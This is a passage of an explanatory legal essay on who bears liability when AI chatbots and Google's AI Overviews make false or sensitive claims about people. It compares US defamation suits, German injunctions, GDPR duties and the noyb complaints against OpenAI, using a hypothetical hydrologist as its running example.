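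In June the judge dismissed *Bouck* because a federal statute bars certain state-law claims about misleading investors. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, but that argument brought their case within the bar. The judge did not reject his earlier reasoning about AI-written text, and the bar would not normally apply to a defamation claim. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes *Bouck* as part of a trend in which courts are more reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity early in a case if AI tools allegedly contributed to the unlawful content.

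A company could argue that its model only remixes what other people have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* contends that this should fail if the plaintiff can show that nobody made the false claim before the chatbot did. The argument would be strongest if an AI Overview copied a false sentence word for word from a web page. Eric Goldman's blog suggests that *Bouck* may leave such copying protected but expose companies to claims over anything new their models write. A summary that rewords somebody else's falsehood, as chatbots did with Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, falls between these two cases.

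Velting's case is easier. The court report was accurate, and no website had ever accused the hydrologist of anything. A model created the false statement by connecting the two women, so the company has no other author to blame. Keene could make the same argument if, as he alleges, the Wikipedia page did not mention a life sentence.

### How notice changes a case

Suppose a chatbot mentions the fine on 1 March, before anyone at the company has heard of Velting. If she were a public figure, she would struggle to prove that anyone there knew the statement was false. On 2 March she writes to the company, quotes the sentence and encloses a court record showing that the person fined was a laboratory technician in another country. An employee reads the letter and agrees with it. If the company can easily block the claim but chooses not to, and the chatbot repeats it in June, she can argue that the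 company published it that time knowing it was false. The letter would not establish actual malice for the March answer, because the company received it afterwards.

Courts have accepted this kind of argument against ordinary publishers, and Adams cites decisions in which a refusal to retract a false statement supported an inference of actual malice. Her opinion also shows that the argument may fail at trial, because the notice has to concern the statement in the lawsuit and the plaintiff has to connect it to the people responsible for publication. Google argued that letters to its legal department did not make that connection. Adams was not convinced that the lawyers fell outside the group responsible, but left the question for discovery.

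If the letter includes supporting documents, the company will find it much harder to claim that it still believed the statement. An employee who doubted an unsupported denial would not necessarily be reckless, because a person whom a court really had fined might also write to deny it. Asking for a correction can also preserve a claim for punitive damages. Walters lost his chance of them because he had not asked for one.

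Keene has unusually good evidence on this point if his account is accurate. He alleges that he complained three times in 2025, and that Google apologised and blamed its AI. Such an apology would make it hard for Google to claim later that nobody there knew the statement was false. The alleged overview of 15 June 2026 repeats the Butner claim almost exactly, so his earlier complaints would have covered it. They may not have covered the newer descriptions of him as a gun dealer and a kingpin.

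Google could still argue that it tried to remove the error and failed. AI systems can repeat a corrected mistake for technical reasons, and a failed repair does not by itself prove that anyone was reckless. The amended complaint accuses Google of failing to take reasonable steps, which sounds more like negligence than actual malice. To prove actual malice, Keene will probably need internal messages showing that employees expected the false statements to continue and allowed it.

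A private plaintiff could use the same evidence more easily. If Velting only had to prove negligence, she could ask a jury whether a reasonable company would have ignored her letter, without having to prove what any employee believed. Notice would also help her claim more than her provable losses, because even private plaintiffs must prove actual malice to recover presumed or punitive damages on matters of public concern.

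### A private plaintiff with lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have a stronger case than any of these men. It sued Google in state court in March 2025, alleging that AI Overviews falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it over deceptive sales practices. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, Wolf River's sales representatives noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers told them they had backed out because of what they found on Google. The complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim.

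Wolf River's complaint identifies one customer who allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract on 5 March 2025, even after the chief executive had explained that the information was false. In a letter accompanying the complaint, the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and it later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. These are the company's own figures, and Google can dispute how many customers left because of the AI overviews. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River is apparently a private plaintiff and seems able to document its financial losses.

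The courts have so far dealt with whether the case belongs in state or federal court. Google moved it to federal court on 9 June 2025, almost three months after receiving the complaint and the letter. The deadline was 30 days, and on 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state court. There is no later ruling in news coverage.

Few private individuals could produce evidence like Wolf River's. Its customers had already signed contracts, so the company could see who had left and ask them why. Jeffery Battle, the aerospace educator whom Bing conflated with a convicted man, could not keep his dispute in open court because his Microsoft account had an arbitration clause. Velting might have no account with the company, and so no such clause, but the manager who read about her fine could hire somebody else and has no reason to tell her why.

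## How have courts elsewhere assigned responsibility?

In Germany, Nora Velting could ask a court to order a company to stop repeating the claim about her fine. She would not have to prove that anyone at the company knew the claim was false, or that she had lost a job because of it. In 2026, a Munich court granted two publishing companies an order like this against Google, and an Aachen court granted one to a doctor. A Berlin court refused a perfume company's request the same year, partly because the judges did not see AI-written summaries as Google's own communication.

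### Direct and indirect responsibility

German law protects reputation through a general right of personality, which courts derive from the constitution. Someone whose right is violated can demand that the *Störer* (roughly, "interferer") stop. A direct interferer causes the violation, while an indirect interferer deliberately contributes to someone else's violation. A court can order either to stop even if they were not at fault, but an indirect interferer is responsible only after neglecting a duty to check.

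Suppose a blogger writes that Velting falsified water samples, and Google lists the post among its search results. The blogger is a direct interferer, but Google has only helped readers find the post. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* describes a 2018 ruling on such results by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Under that ruling, a search engine has to act only after receiving specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that a search company has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists, and that a duty to check every page could put search engines out of business. Velting's complaint about the blog might well fail under this rule, because nobody at Google could tell at first glance whether a court had fined her.

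In 2013 the same court took a similar approach to autocomplete, the feature that suggests search terms as people type. Google's software generates the suggestions, but Google had to act only after learning that one violated somebody's rights. A search engine loses this protection if it adopts other people's content as its own, which depends on whether a reasonable user would think it had taken responsibility for that content.

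### The Munich publishers

In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court had to decide whether these rules also covered AI Overviews. The case concerned a publishing house that runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When users typed the shop's name, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026 the publishers recorded two AI Overviews that this search produced. One began, in TCI Law's translation, "Yes, there are indications of scams and unscrupulous practices". Between them, the overviews claimed that the business lured customers into subscription traps, billed people after telephone calls that never took place, and often changed its name to avoid identification. They also advised readers on how to respond.

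The overviews had confused the publishers with other companies. The claim about telephone calls evidently came from a law firm's online warning, which the overview cited even though the warning did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies, and the publishers supplied a sworn statement that no connection existed.

Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February produced a similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

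The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, which made Google a direct interferer. The overviews answered the user's question with a "yes", summarised the material in their own words, and organised it under headings that appeared on none of the linked pages. More importantly, they included claims found on none of those pages. The judges held Google responsible for the result because Google had chosen to offer the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

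Google argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that people know not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A newspaper is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article would correct the reader's impression. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its links. The American judge in James Keene's case answered Google's argument about links in a similar way.

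The court denied Google an intermediary's protections for much the same reason. The European Union's Digital Services Act shields companies that store other people's content, but the court held that Google had gone beyond storage by producing statements of its own. Even if the Act had protected Google, it would still have let the court order the company to end a violation. The judges also declined to extend the 2018 rule for search results, because Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting their authors, and people can search the web well without AI Overviews.

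The court's best argument is that the publishers had no claim against the law firm, because it had written about somebody else. If Google had to correct only obvious errors, nobody would be responsible for a false statement that took some work to disprove. Velting would face the same problem, because the reporter who covered the technician's fine got the story right.

### What Google has to check

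After a complaint, Google must compare the disputed overview with its sources, even if the error is not obvious. Because the publishers had complained, the judges did not decide whether Google has any duty to check before a complaint. TCI Law reads the judgment as more demanding and asks how Google could prevent errors that nobody has reported. An AI that never wrote anything negative about a person or company would be safe but useless to someone who wanted to know whether an email was a scam. That concern is fair, but a duty that began with a complaint would largely avoid the problem.

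Comparing an overview with its sources should catch a claim that none of them contains. It is less certain to help Velting, because her name appears in the court report. Whoever checked her complaint would have to notice that the report was about a laboratory technician with the same name in another country.

Where a claim seriously damaged the publishers' reputation, the court required Google to show that it was true. Google produced critical customer reviews, but the judges did not accept unverified posts by unknown users as evidence. The claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt-collection company was less damaging, so they had to disprove it. They lost on that point because their sworn statement didn't mention it.

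The judges classified some of the accusations, including the one about "dubious business practices", as opinions. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but they gave that protection less weight because the opinion rested on false facts and was generated by an algorithm. They classified statements about a person's state of mind as factual if evidence can settle them. Velting might therefore be able to challenge the claim that she wants every large dam demolished, although she would still have to show that it violated her rights.

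### The order and its limits

The injunction forbids Google from repeating eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, as they appeared in the recorded overviews. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for members of Google's management. The judges refused to limit the order to Germany.

Google argued that no order was necessary because the overviews had changed, and newer ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The judges rejected this argument because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated the claims, and its algorithms might produce them again.

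This was an interim ruling, and a full trial could lead to a different result. Because the claimants were companies, the court also did not have to consider European data protection law, which covers only individuals. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who described the errors as "specific and narrow" and said the company planned to appeal. Google had one month to appeal, and according to TCI Law, it is not known whether it did.

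### The Berlin perfume case

Four days after the Munich judgment, another regional court took a different view of the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor sued for trademark infringement and unfair competition because answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode named cheap imitations of its perfumes and linked to the sellers. The case did not concern anyone's reputation, and the distributor did not argue that Google had ignored a complaint.

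A company infringes a trademark in this way only if it controls how the name appears and uses it in its own commercial communication. The Berlin judges found that Google did neither. In their view, a reasonably attentive user sees an AI summary as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. The summary's content depends on what other people have published. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine does not compete with a perfume seller.

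The best argument for the Berlin view is that no one at Google chooses what a summary contains. The system generates a new one for each query from pages that other people wrote. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, argues that treating every summary as Google's own statement could greatly expand its liability and encourage it to suppress too much. A company afraid of lawsuits might suppress accurate warnings about scams along with false ones.

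The argument for the Munich view is strongest when the summary contains something that no source does. Google's staff chose to put a machine that writes such sentences above the search results, and only they can change it, even though they did not choose the words.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's analysis, suggests that the rulings do not necessarily conflict, because the summaries in the Berlin case largely stayed within the search results while those in the Munich case went beyond them. That explains the different outcomes, and a later court could accept both. The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Munich judges thought that users would take a summary as a complete answer and that Google controlled the algorithms behind it. The Berlin judges thought that users would see a digest of other people's pages, even if the AI did not expressly refer to its sources,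 and that Google did not steer the content.

The Berlin reasoning would not work for Velting's profile, because nobody else had published the false claim about her.

### A doctor in Aachen

On 24 September 2026, the Aachen Regional Court followed the Munich ruling in a case about an error much like Velting's. The claimant had been a professor and head physician at a university hospital until that summer. On 28 August, a colleague told him what Google's AI Mode produced when someone searched for his name with the German word for suspension from work. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the output described him as having harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job with a six-figure severance payment, and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. The AI had apparently attached his name to the story of another former senior employee of the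 hospital. The newspaper articles it cited did not name him.

The doctor wrote to Google that day and explained the mistake, but Google declined to act. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that a lawyer's warning on 15 September also failed, and that searches with other terms brought up similar texts. The court prohibited three versions of the answer 27 days after the doctor first heard of them. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, another lawyer's account, adds that the judges issued the order without hearing Google first. In Delaware, Robby Starbuck waited about nine months to learn that his case could continue.

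The judges held Google responsible because it provides the AI, which makes new statements by combining sources. They also relied on the two complaints, so it is less clear how they would have ruled on an error nobody had reported.

In the court's opinion, Google could easily have checked the claims by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the error. That test is questionable because a chatbot may also agree with a false objection. Having an employee read the cited articles and look for the doctor's name would have been safer.

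The doctor's evidence was unusually strong. He supplied a sworn statement, and the judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else. They would probably not know about a laboratory technician's fine in another country, so Velting should bring the court record.

### Other German rulings

Courts have also applied other branches of German law to AI-written text. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes a Frankfurt decision from September 2025 that opened up competition law as a way to challenge false AI summaries. Plastic surgeons had objected to an AI Overview about an operation they perform. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports that they lost because the judges found the overview "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. The court still thought that a false overview could be unlawful.

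Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists two more rulings. In September 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. The chatbot was probably Grok, which runs on X, since Pfitzer mentions a comparable decision about it. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law and permitted an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno sees the German courts as converging, but he doesn't discuss the Berlin ruling, which makes the trend look less uniform. A Federal Court of Justice decision in the Hamm case could give lower courts firmer guidance.

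### What a subject has to prove

The Munich and Aachen cases suggest that Velting would have an easier time in Germany if she mainly wanted the claim to stop. The table compares an American suit for compensation with a German request for an interim order.

| | American defamation claim | German interim order |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | She generally has to prove that the claim is false. | The publisher has to show that a seriously damaging claim is true. |
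| Fault | She must prove negligence, or actual malice if she is a public figure. | She does not have to prove fault. |
| Readers | Somebody else must have received the statement. | She needs credible evidence that the text appeared. |
| Harm | The rules vary by state, and some require proof. | The claim must violate her rights, and the publisher might repeat it. |

The most important difference is in how the courts treat fault. An American court would ask what the company's staff knew or should have known, while the Munich judges asked whose statement it was. A complaint still matters in Germany, since the courts in Munich and Aachen each relied on one, but it serves to make the company check the statement rather than to prove what its employees knew.

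The evidence is also easier to collect. The publishers persuaded the Munich court with emailed copies of the overviews and a printout of a results page, and did not have to name a customer who had believed the claims. The Aachen judges considered the matter urgent partly because anyone could call up the answer. Velting could rely on a dated screenshot and a sworn statement, but she would have to act quickly, because Pfitzer warns that a court may decide a case is not urgent if the claimant has waited too long.

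These orders awarded no compensation to the publishers or the doctor. Under the German Civil Code, Velting could claim damages only by showing that the company acted intentionally or negligently. She would also have to prove that she lost the job because of the false fine, and that would be as hard in Munich as in Georgia.

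## Does European data protection law require consent, notice or accuracy?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, covers almost any organised use of information about a living, identifiable person, even if the information is true or flattering. A publisher can usually describe Nora Velting's job without her consent, but it generally has to tell her that it is using data about her, and it must take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate. To write about her politics or health, it needs a stronger justification, often her explicit consent.

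Suppose a European directory site uses another company's model to generate and publish this profile:

> Nora Velting is a hydrologist at the Tessel Water Institute. She supports the Green Party. In 2022 she took six months off work to be treated for depression.

She does work at the institute, but the illness was another woman's. She also votes for the Greens, which she has never told anyone and the model guessed from her research on rivers.

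### Who has to comply

Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The directory site is a controller because it decided to publish a profile of Velting, even though a model generated the text. The developer is the controller for the data it used to train the model. If it runs the model only on the site's instructions, it may count as a processor when doing so, meaning a contractor with fewer duties. OpenAI both trains the model behind ChatGPT and offers the chatbot to the public, so it cannot argue that a separate publisher is responsible.

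Several organisations can be controllers of the same data. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, quotes the EU Court of Justice's test, under which anyone who influences the use of data for their own purposes, and so helps to determine the purposes and means of that use, is a controller. Controllers need not decide jointly or bear equal responsibility. The manager who asks a chatbot about Velting may also become a controller by using the answer to choose whom to hire. A neighbour who asked out of curiosity would not, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities.

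### When a publisher can do without consent

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data. Publishers more often rely on another, legitimate interest, which has three conditions. The controller must have a lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the subject's interests and rights must not outweigh it. Helping people find a hydrologist is a lawful interest, a directory must name hydrologists to do it, and Velting's employer probably lists her job already. The site could therefore publish the first sentence without her consent. Her interests might outweigh the site's if she were hiding from a violent former partner.

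Consent would be an awkward basis for a reference work because it must be freely given, specific and informed, and Velting could withdraw it at any time. If she confirmed that the job title is correct, that would not count as consent unless the site had explained what it planned to do with the data and she had agreed.

### Politics, health and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health, sex life or sexual orientation, and a few other kinds of data, unless a listed exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The rule is stricter because people can lose their jobs or be put in danger when such facts are exposed, and the exposure can't be undone.

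The two exceptions that matter most for profiles are explicit consent and information the subject has "manifestly made public". If Velting had stood for election as a Green, the site could say so. That exception doesn't cover a guess about how she votes, and the site can't defend the guess by arguing that she never disclosed her politics. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the court defines sensitive data broadly enough to include information that reveals such facts by inference.

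False statements can also be sensitive data. Woods notes that the Court of Justice treated a claim about a woman's sex life as sensitive whether or not it was true. Velting never had depression, but the site can't use that to argue that the sentence about depression isn't health data.

The earlier claim that Velting wants governments to demolish all large dams is a less clear case, because it could be a political opinion or a professional judgement. A cautious publisher would treat it as political if dams were an election issue. The false claim about the fine comes under a separate rule if the offence was criminal. That rule generally allows private organisations to use data about criminal convictions only where a law authorises it.

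### Telling people that you have their data

Article 14 applies when a controller obtains data from somewhere other than the subject, as the writer of an AI profile nearly always does. The controller must tell the subject who it is, what kinds of data it has, where it got them, why and on what legal basis it is using them, and what rights she has. It must do this within a month, or by the time it first discloses the data to someone else if that is earlier, so a directory should write to Velting by the time it publishes.

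An Article 14 notice need not include a request for permission or the profile itself. A letter stating that the site holds "employment and health data from public web pages" might satisfy much of Article 14 without revealing the mistake. Velting would then have to request a copy of the profile under her separate right of access.

The duty to notify people does not apply if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Regulators consider how many people are involved, how old the data are and what safeguards exist. The exemption mentions archives, research and statistics in particular, but controllers can also use it for other purposes. A controller that relies on it must still protect people in other ways, such as by posting a notice on its website.

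The best-known dispute about the cost of notice comes from Poland. Bisnode, a company that sells business information, had taken data on several million current and former business owners from public registers. It emailed the roughly 90,000 whose email addresses it had and posted a notice online for everyone else. It estimated that registered letters would cost more than 33 million zlotys, or nearly €8 million. In March 2019, Poland's data protection authority fined Bisnode about 943,000 zlotys (€220,000) and ordered it to notify the people it had not emailed. The authority pointed out that the GDPR did not require registered post. It also noted that more than 12,000 of those emailed (about 13%) had objected to the use of their data. This suggests that many of the others would have wanted to know.

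That December, a Warsaw court agreed that Bisnode had to notify people who were still in business. It set aside the order to notify former owners, whose addresses might be out of date. It also set aside the fine, which the authority would have to recalculate.

Bisnode had addresses for many of the people it failed to notify, and its business was selling information about them. The directory site's operator is in much the same position, since it has a page on Velting and could quickly find her work email. A developer has a much stronger claim to the exemption for the millions of people who appear in its training text, because it has no list of them and no addresses. A chatbot provider falls between the two, because it can't know that its service will describe Velting until somebody asks about her, and by then a letter would arrive too late to affect the answer.

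### Accuracy, correction and objection

A controller must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, given what it uses the data for. This duty is demanding but doesn't guarantee accuracy, so one wrong sentence doesn't prove a violation. Unlike an American court in a defamation case, a regulator does not ask whether an error made anyone think less of the person described, so even a wrong birthday can be enough for a violation.

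Velting can also act for herself. She can demand rectification of false statements, and the site must normally respond within a month. She can demand erasure of statements the site had no right to publish, including true ones. If the site relies on legitimate interest, she can object on grounds that relate to her own situation, and it must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The three sentences of her profile come out differently:

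| Statement | Can the site publish it without consent? | What can Velting demand? |
|---|---|---|
| She is a hydrologist at the institute. | Probably, on the basis of legitimate interest. | Correction if it becomes out of date. She can object, but would need a good personal reason. |
| She supports the Green Party. | No, because she has not made it public. | Erasure, although it is true. |
| She took time off for depression. | No. | Erasure, because it is sensitive as well as false. |

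A controller that corrects or erases data must also tell each recipient about the change, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The manager who has already read the profile might therefore learn of the change. The directory probably has no record of its readers. A chatbot service often does, because it stores conversations under its users' accounts, but it would have to search those conversations for statements about her.

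### Journalism and academic writing

Because journalists and biographers often write about people without their consent, the GDPR requires each member state to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to create exemptions where necessary for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary work. The details vary by country, and the exemptions are not a defence to a defamation claim.

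The Court of Justice reads "journalism" broadly, as an activity whose purpose is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. This definition can cover people outside the media, but it does not cover everything on the internet. In its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, the court said a search engine's links did not appear to be journalism, even if the newspaper article they led to was.

A reporter who used a model to draft an article about Velting, checked it and decided that her politics mattered to the story would have a strong claim to the journalism exemption. So would a historian of the Tessel Dam who did the same. A directory that generates a million profiles and publishes them unread has a weak claim, because nobody decided that the public needed to know about Velting's depression. An AI-written encyclopedia is harder to classify because it informs the public, as a printed one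 does, but perhaps no person decided what to include. Even without the exemption, freedom of expression can limit the right to erasure, so a site might be allowed to keep a true and relevant statement about a public figure.

### Two complaints about ChatGPT

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has tested the duty of accuracy in two complaints against OpenAI. The better known concerns a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), he asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It replied that his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said a court had convicted him of murdering them and attempting to murder a third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

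Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the complaint describes the difference between their ages as "eerily similar" to the one in the answer. Those details would have made the answer more convincing to people who knew him, and harder to dismiss as being about somebody else with his name.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". On 20 March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order the company to delete the output and fine-tune (further train) its model so that it produced accurate results about him. Noyb also asked the authority to restrict the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

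The complaint treats OpenAI's warning to users that output may be inaccurate as an admission that its model cannot comply with the law. That goes too far, because the law requires reasonable steps, and a company can take those and still make mistakes. The better argument is that OpenAI had received a specific complaint about an accusation of murder and, on noyb's account, answered it with a form letter.

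By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT no longer told the story when asked about Holmen. This is an improvement for him, but it doesn't show that OpenAI corrected anything in the model. noyb also pointed out that the original conversation still existed.

By 30 June 2025, the case had moved to the Data Protection Commission in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European subsidiary. noyb had tried to prevent this by arguing in its complaint that the Dublin office was "pro forma", with 22 employees visible on LinkedIn, most of them in sales or customer support. noyb still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it, whereas the doctor in Aachen obtained his court order in 27 days.

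The older complaint concerns a wrong date of birth. heise online reports that OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. The error is trivial compared with Holmen's, but it is a clearer test of accuracy because a date of birth is not open to interpretation. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the group filed the complaint in Austria on 29 April 2024, and that it also concerned access to the data. The Austrian authority attempted conciliation and concluded in September 2024 that the matter was not for Austria alone. An Irish complaint-handling unit received the complaint in January 2025, and it was still pending in December 2025.

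OpenAI's reply raises the hard question of whether technical difficulty should excuse a company from the duty of accuracy, which is separate from whether developers can correct a single date in a model. If it did, the duty would be weakest for the products that make the most mistakes. But a regulator that never accepted this excuse might have to ban a useful service over a wrong date of birth. The phrase "every reasonable step" allows a middle course, such as requiring the service to block the false date and say that the correct one is unavailable.

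A developer might also argue that its model contains no data about Holmen to correct. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the view in 2024 that a language model does not itself store personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities coordinate, decided later that year that this depends on the model. Either way, a chatbot's answer about a named man is personal data, and the company that generates it still has duties over what it displays.

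### Why Italy's fine failed

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, is the only European regulator to have fined OpenAI over ChatGPT's launch. On 2 November 2024, it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. On 18 March 2026, a Rome court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it.

The GDPR has a "one-stop shop" for companies that use personal data across borders. The authority in the country of a company's main European establishment takes the lead, and the others cooperate with it. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, OpenAI had no European establishment, so every national authority could act. Italy's Garante opened its formal case on 26 January 2024, before the Irish authority recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's European establishment on 15 February.

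The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and had sent only the continuing ones to Dublin. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already adopted a final decision. The Garante adopted its final decision nine months too late. Judge Damiana Colla added that a court following the Garante's approach would have to examine the substance of each violation to find out which authority was allowed to investigate it. Other European authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

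The court did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds, so its ruling does not decide whether the company broke the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm observes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) that in practice the result still amounts to a defeat on the merits for the Garante.

The fine would not have helped Velting much even if the court had upheld it, because none of the violations in the court's summary concerns a false statement about a person. They concern a data breach that OpenAI had not reported to the Garante, the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks and an earlier information campaign.

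The case shows how little formal enforcement there has been. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the Italian fine the only final GDPR enforcement decision about the period when generative AI reached the public. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations, the Polish one after a security researcher complained about invented biographical details, but none had published a decision by March 2026. Fines are rare under the GDPR in general. Only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in one, according to EDPB figures cited by PPC Land (2026).

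Regulators have achieved more with pressure that stopped short of fines. Within weeks of the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to opt out of having their data used for training. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year, and went to court to make X stop using such posts for Grok. These interventions changed how companies handle everyone's data, but did not settle what a company owes a man whom its chatbot has called a murderer.

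### The Russmedia ruling

A case that did not involve AI is the closest the Court of Justice has come to requiring consent before publication. On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia deleted it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

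A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded the woman €7,000. On appeal, another court found for Russmedia, which it regarded as a mere host for its users' content. A higher court then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law. The Court of Justice answered on 2 December 2025, more than seven years after the advertisement appeared, and left the Romanian court to decide the dispute.

The judges held that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement. The company had not written the advertisement, but the woman's details reached the public only through its marketplace. Woods explains that the judges also relied on Russmedia's terms of use, which let it copy, modify and pass on users' content, and on the fact that it accepted anonymous advertisements.

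As a controller, Russmedia had duties before publication, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Data protection* (2025), a press release on the judgment. The operator of a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and verify whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that the person described has given explicit consent or that another Article 9 exception applies. The operator must also take measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements. It cannot avoid these duties by relying on the exemption that protects hosts from liability for their users' content.

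Lawyers disagree about how many other services the ruling covers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads it as requiring marketplaces to screen users' content for personal data before publication if they use those data for their own commercial purposes. Another firm, Reed Smith, suggests that platforms with narrower terms of use might not be controllers. Woods thinks the court listed its reasons as alternatives, so any one could be enough, but she also stresses that the ruling depended heavily on the data being sensitive.

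### Could it apply to AI-written profiles?

Much of the argument about Russmedia's responsibility would not arise for Velting's profile. The directory site can't blame an anonymous user, because no user wrote the text. The site commissioned the profile and publishes it for its own purposes. It would also struggle to claim a host's exemption, for much the same reason that the Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes two later rulings in which the Court of Justice narrowed that exemption further.

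The court noted that once information is online, other sites may reproduce it until the subject can no longer get it deleted. This concern also applies to a directory page, since other AI systems may draw on it.

If the ruling does extend this far, the site would have to check for sensitive claims before publishing. It has no advertiser whose identity it could verify, so it would need Velting's explicit consent or another exception to publish the sentences about her politics and her illness. In practice, leaving them out would usually be easier. A company that can generate biographies could easily build a filter to remove statements about the health of private individuals. The filter would miss some, and it might also remove a head of government's party unless it was designed to allow for the exception for facts that people have made public.

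The ruling does not require consent for ordinary personal data, so it would not stop a site from publishing the wrong employer or doctorate for Velting without asking her. It also does not require sites to have subjects check whole profiles. The marketplace has to establish consent to the sensitive data, and a subject could give that consent without reading the rest of the profile.

It is also doubtful whether the ruling covers a chatbot's answer. The judges were concerned with an advertisement that any internet user could see and copy, while a chatbot's answer goes to one person. Nobody could obtain Velting's consent in the seconds before the answer appears, so a duty to check would in effect require the chatbot to refuse. Refusing might be right when the question is about her depression, but a user who asks about a minister's published views has a good reason to expect an answer.

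Google could argue that its AI Overviews deserve the milder treatment that the same court gave search links in 2019. The court ruled that the ban on processing sensitive data covers search engines, but only through a check after the person concerned makes a request, because a search engine does not put the data on the web page. As in the German cases, the argument is much weaker if the summary makes a claim that no linked page contains, such as the claim about Velting's supposed illness.

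Freedom of expression also limits how far the ruling applies. The case concerned a false advertisement for sexual services, which had no public value for the court to weigh, but a profile of a judge that mentions her membership of a political party may have a great deal of public value. A commentary on LexBlog warns against overstating the judgment's value as a precedent even for ordinary platforms, and the warning applies even more strongly to text that informs the public.

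### Proposed changes to the GDPR

EU lawmakers may soon make it easier for AI companies to use personal data without consent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their own version in the Council on 21 October 2026, but the package is not yet law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and that the institutions will then negotiate.

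A new article on AI in the Council's version would let companies rely on legitimate interest to use personal data in developing and operating AI systems, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Many already do, but the legal position is disputed. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of data lawful if AI were involved, including the use of data about people who have never been customers of an AI company.

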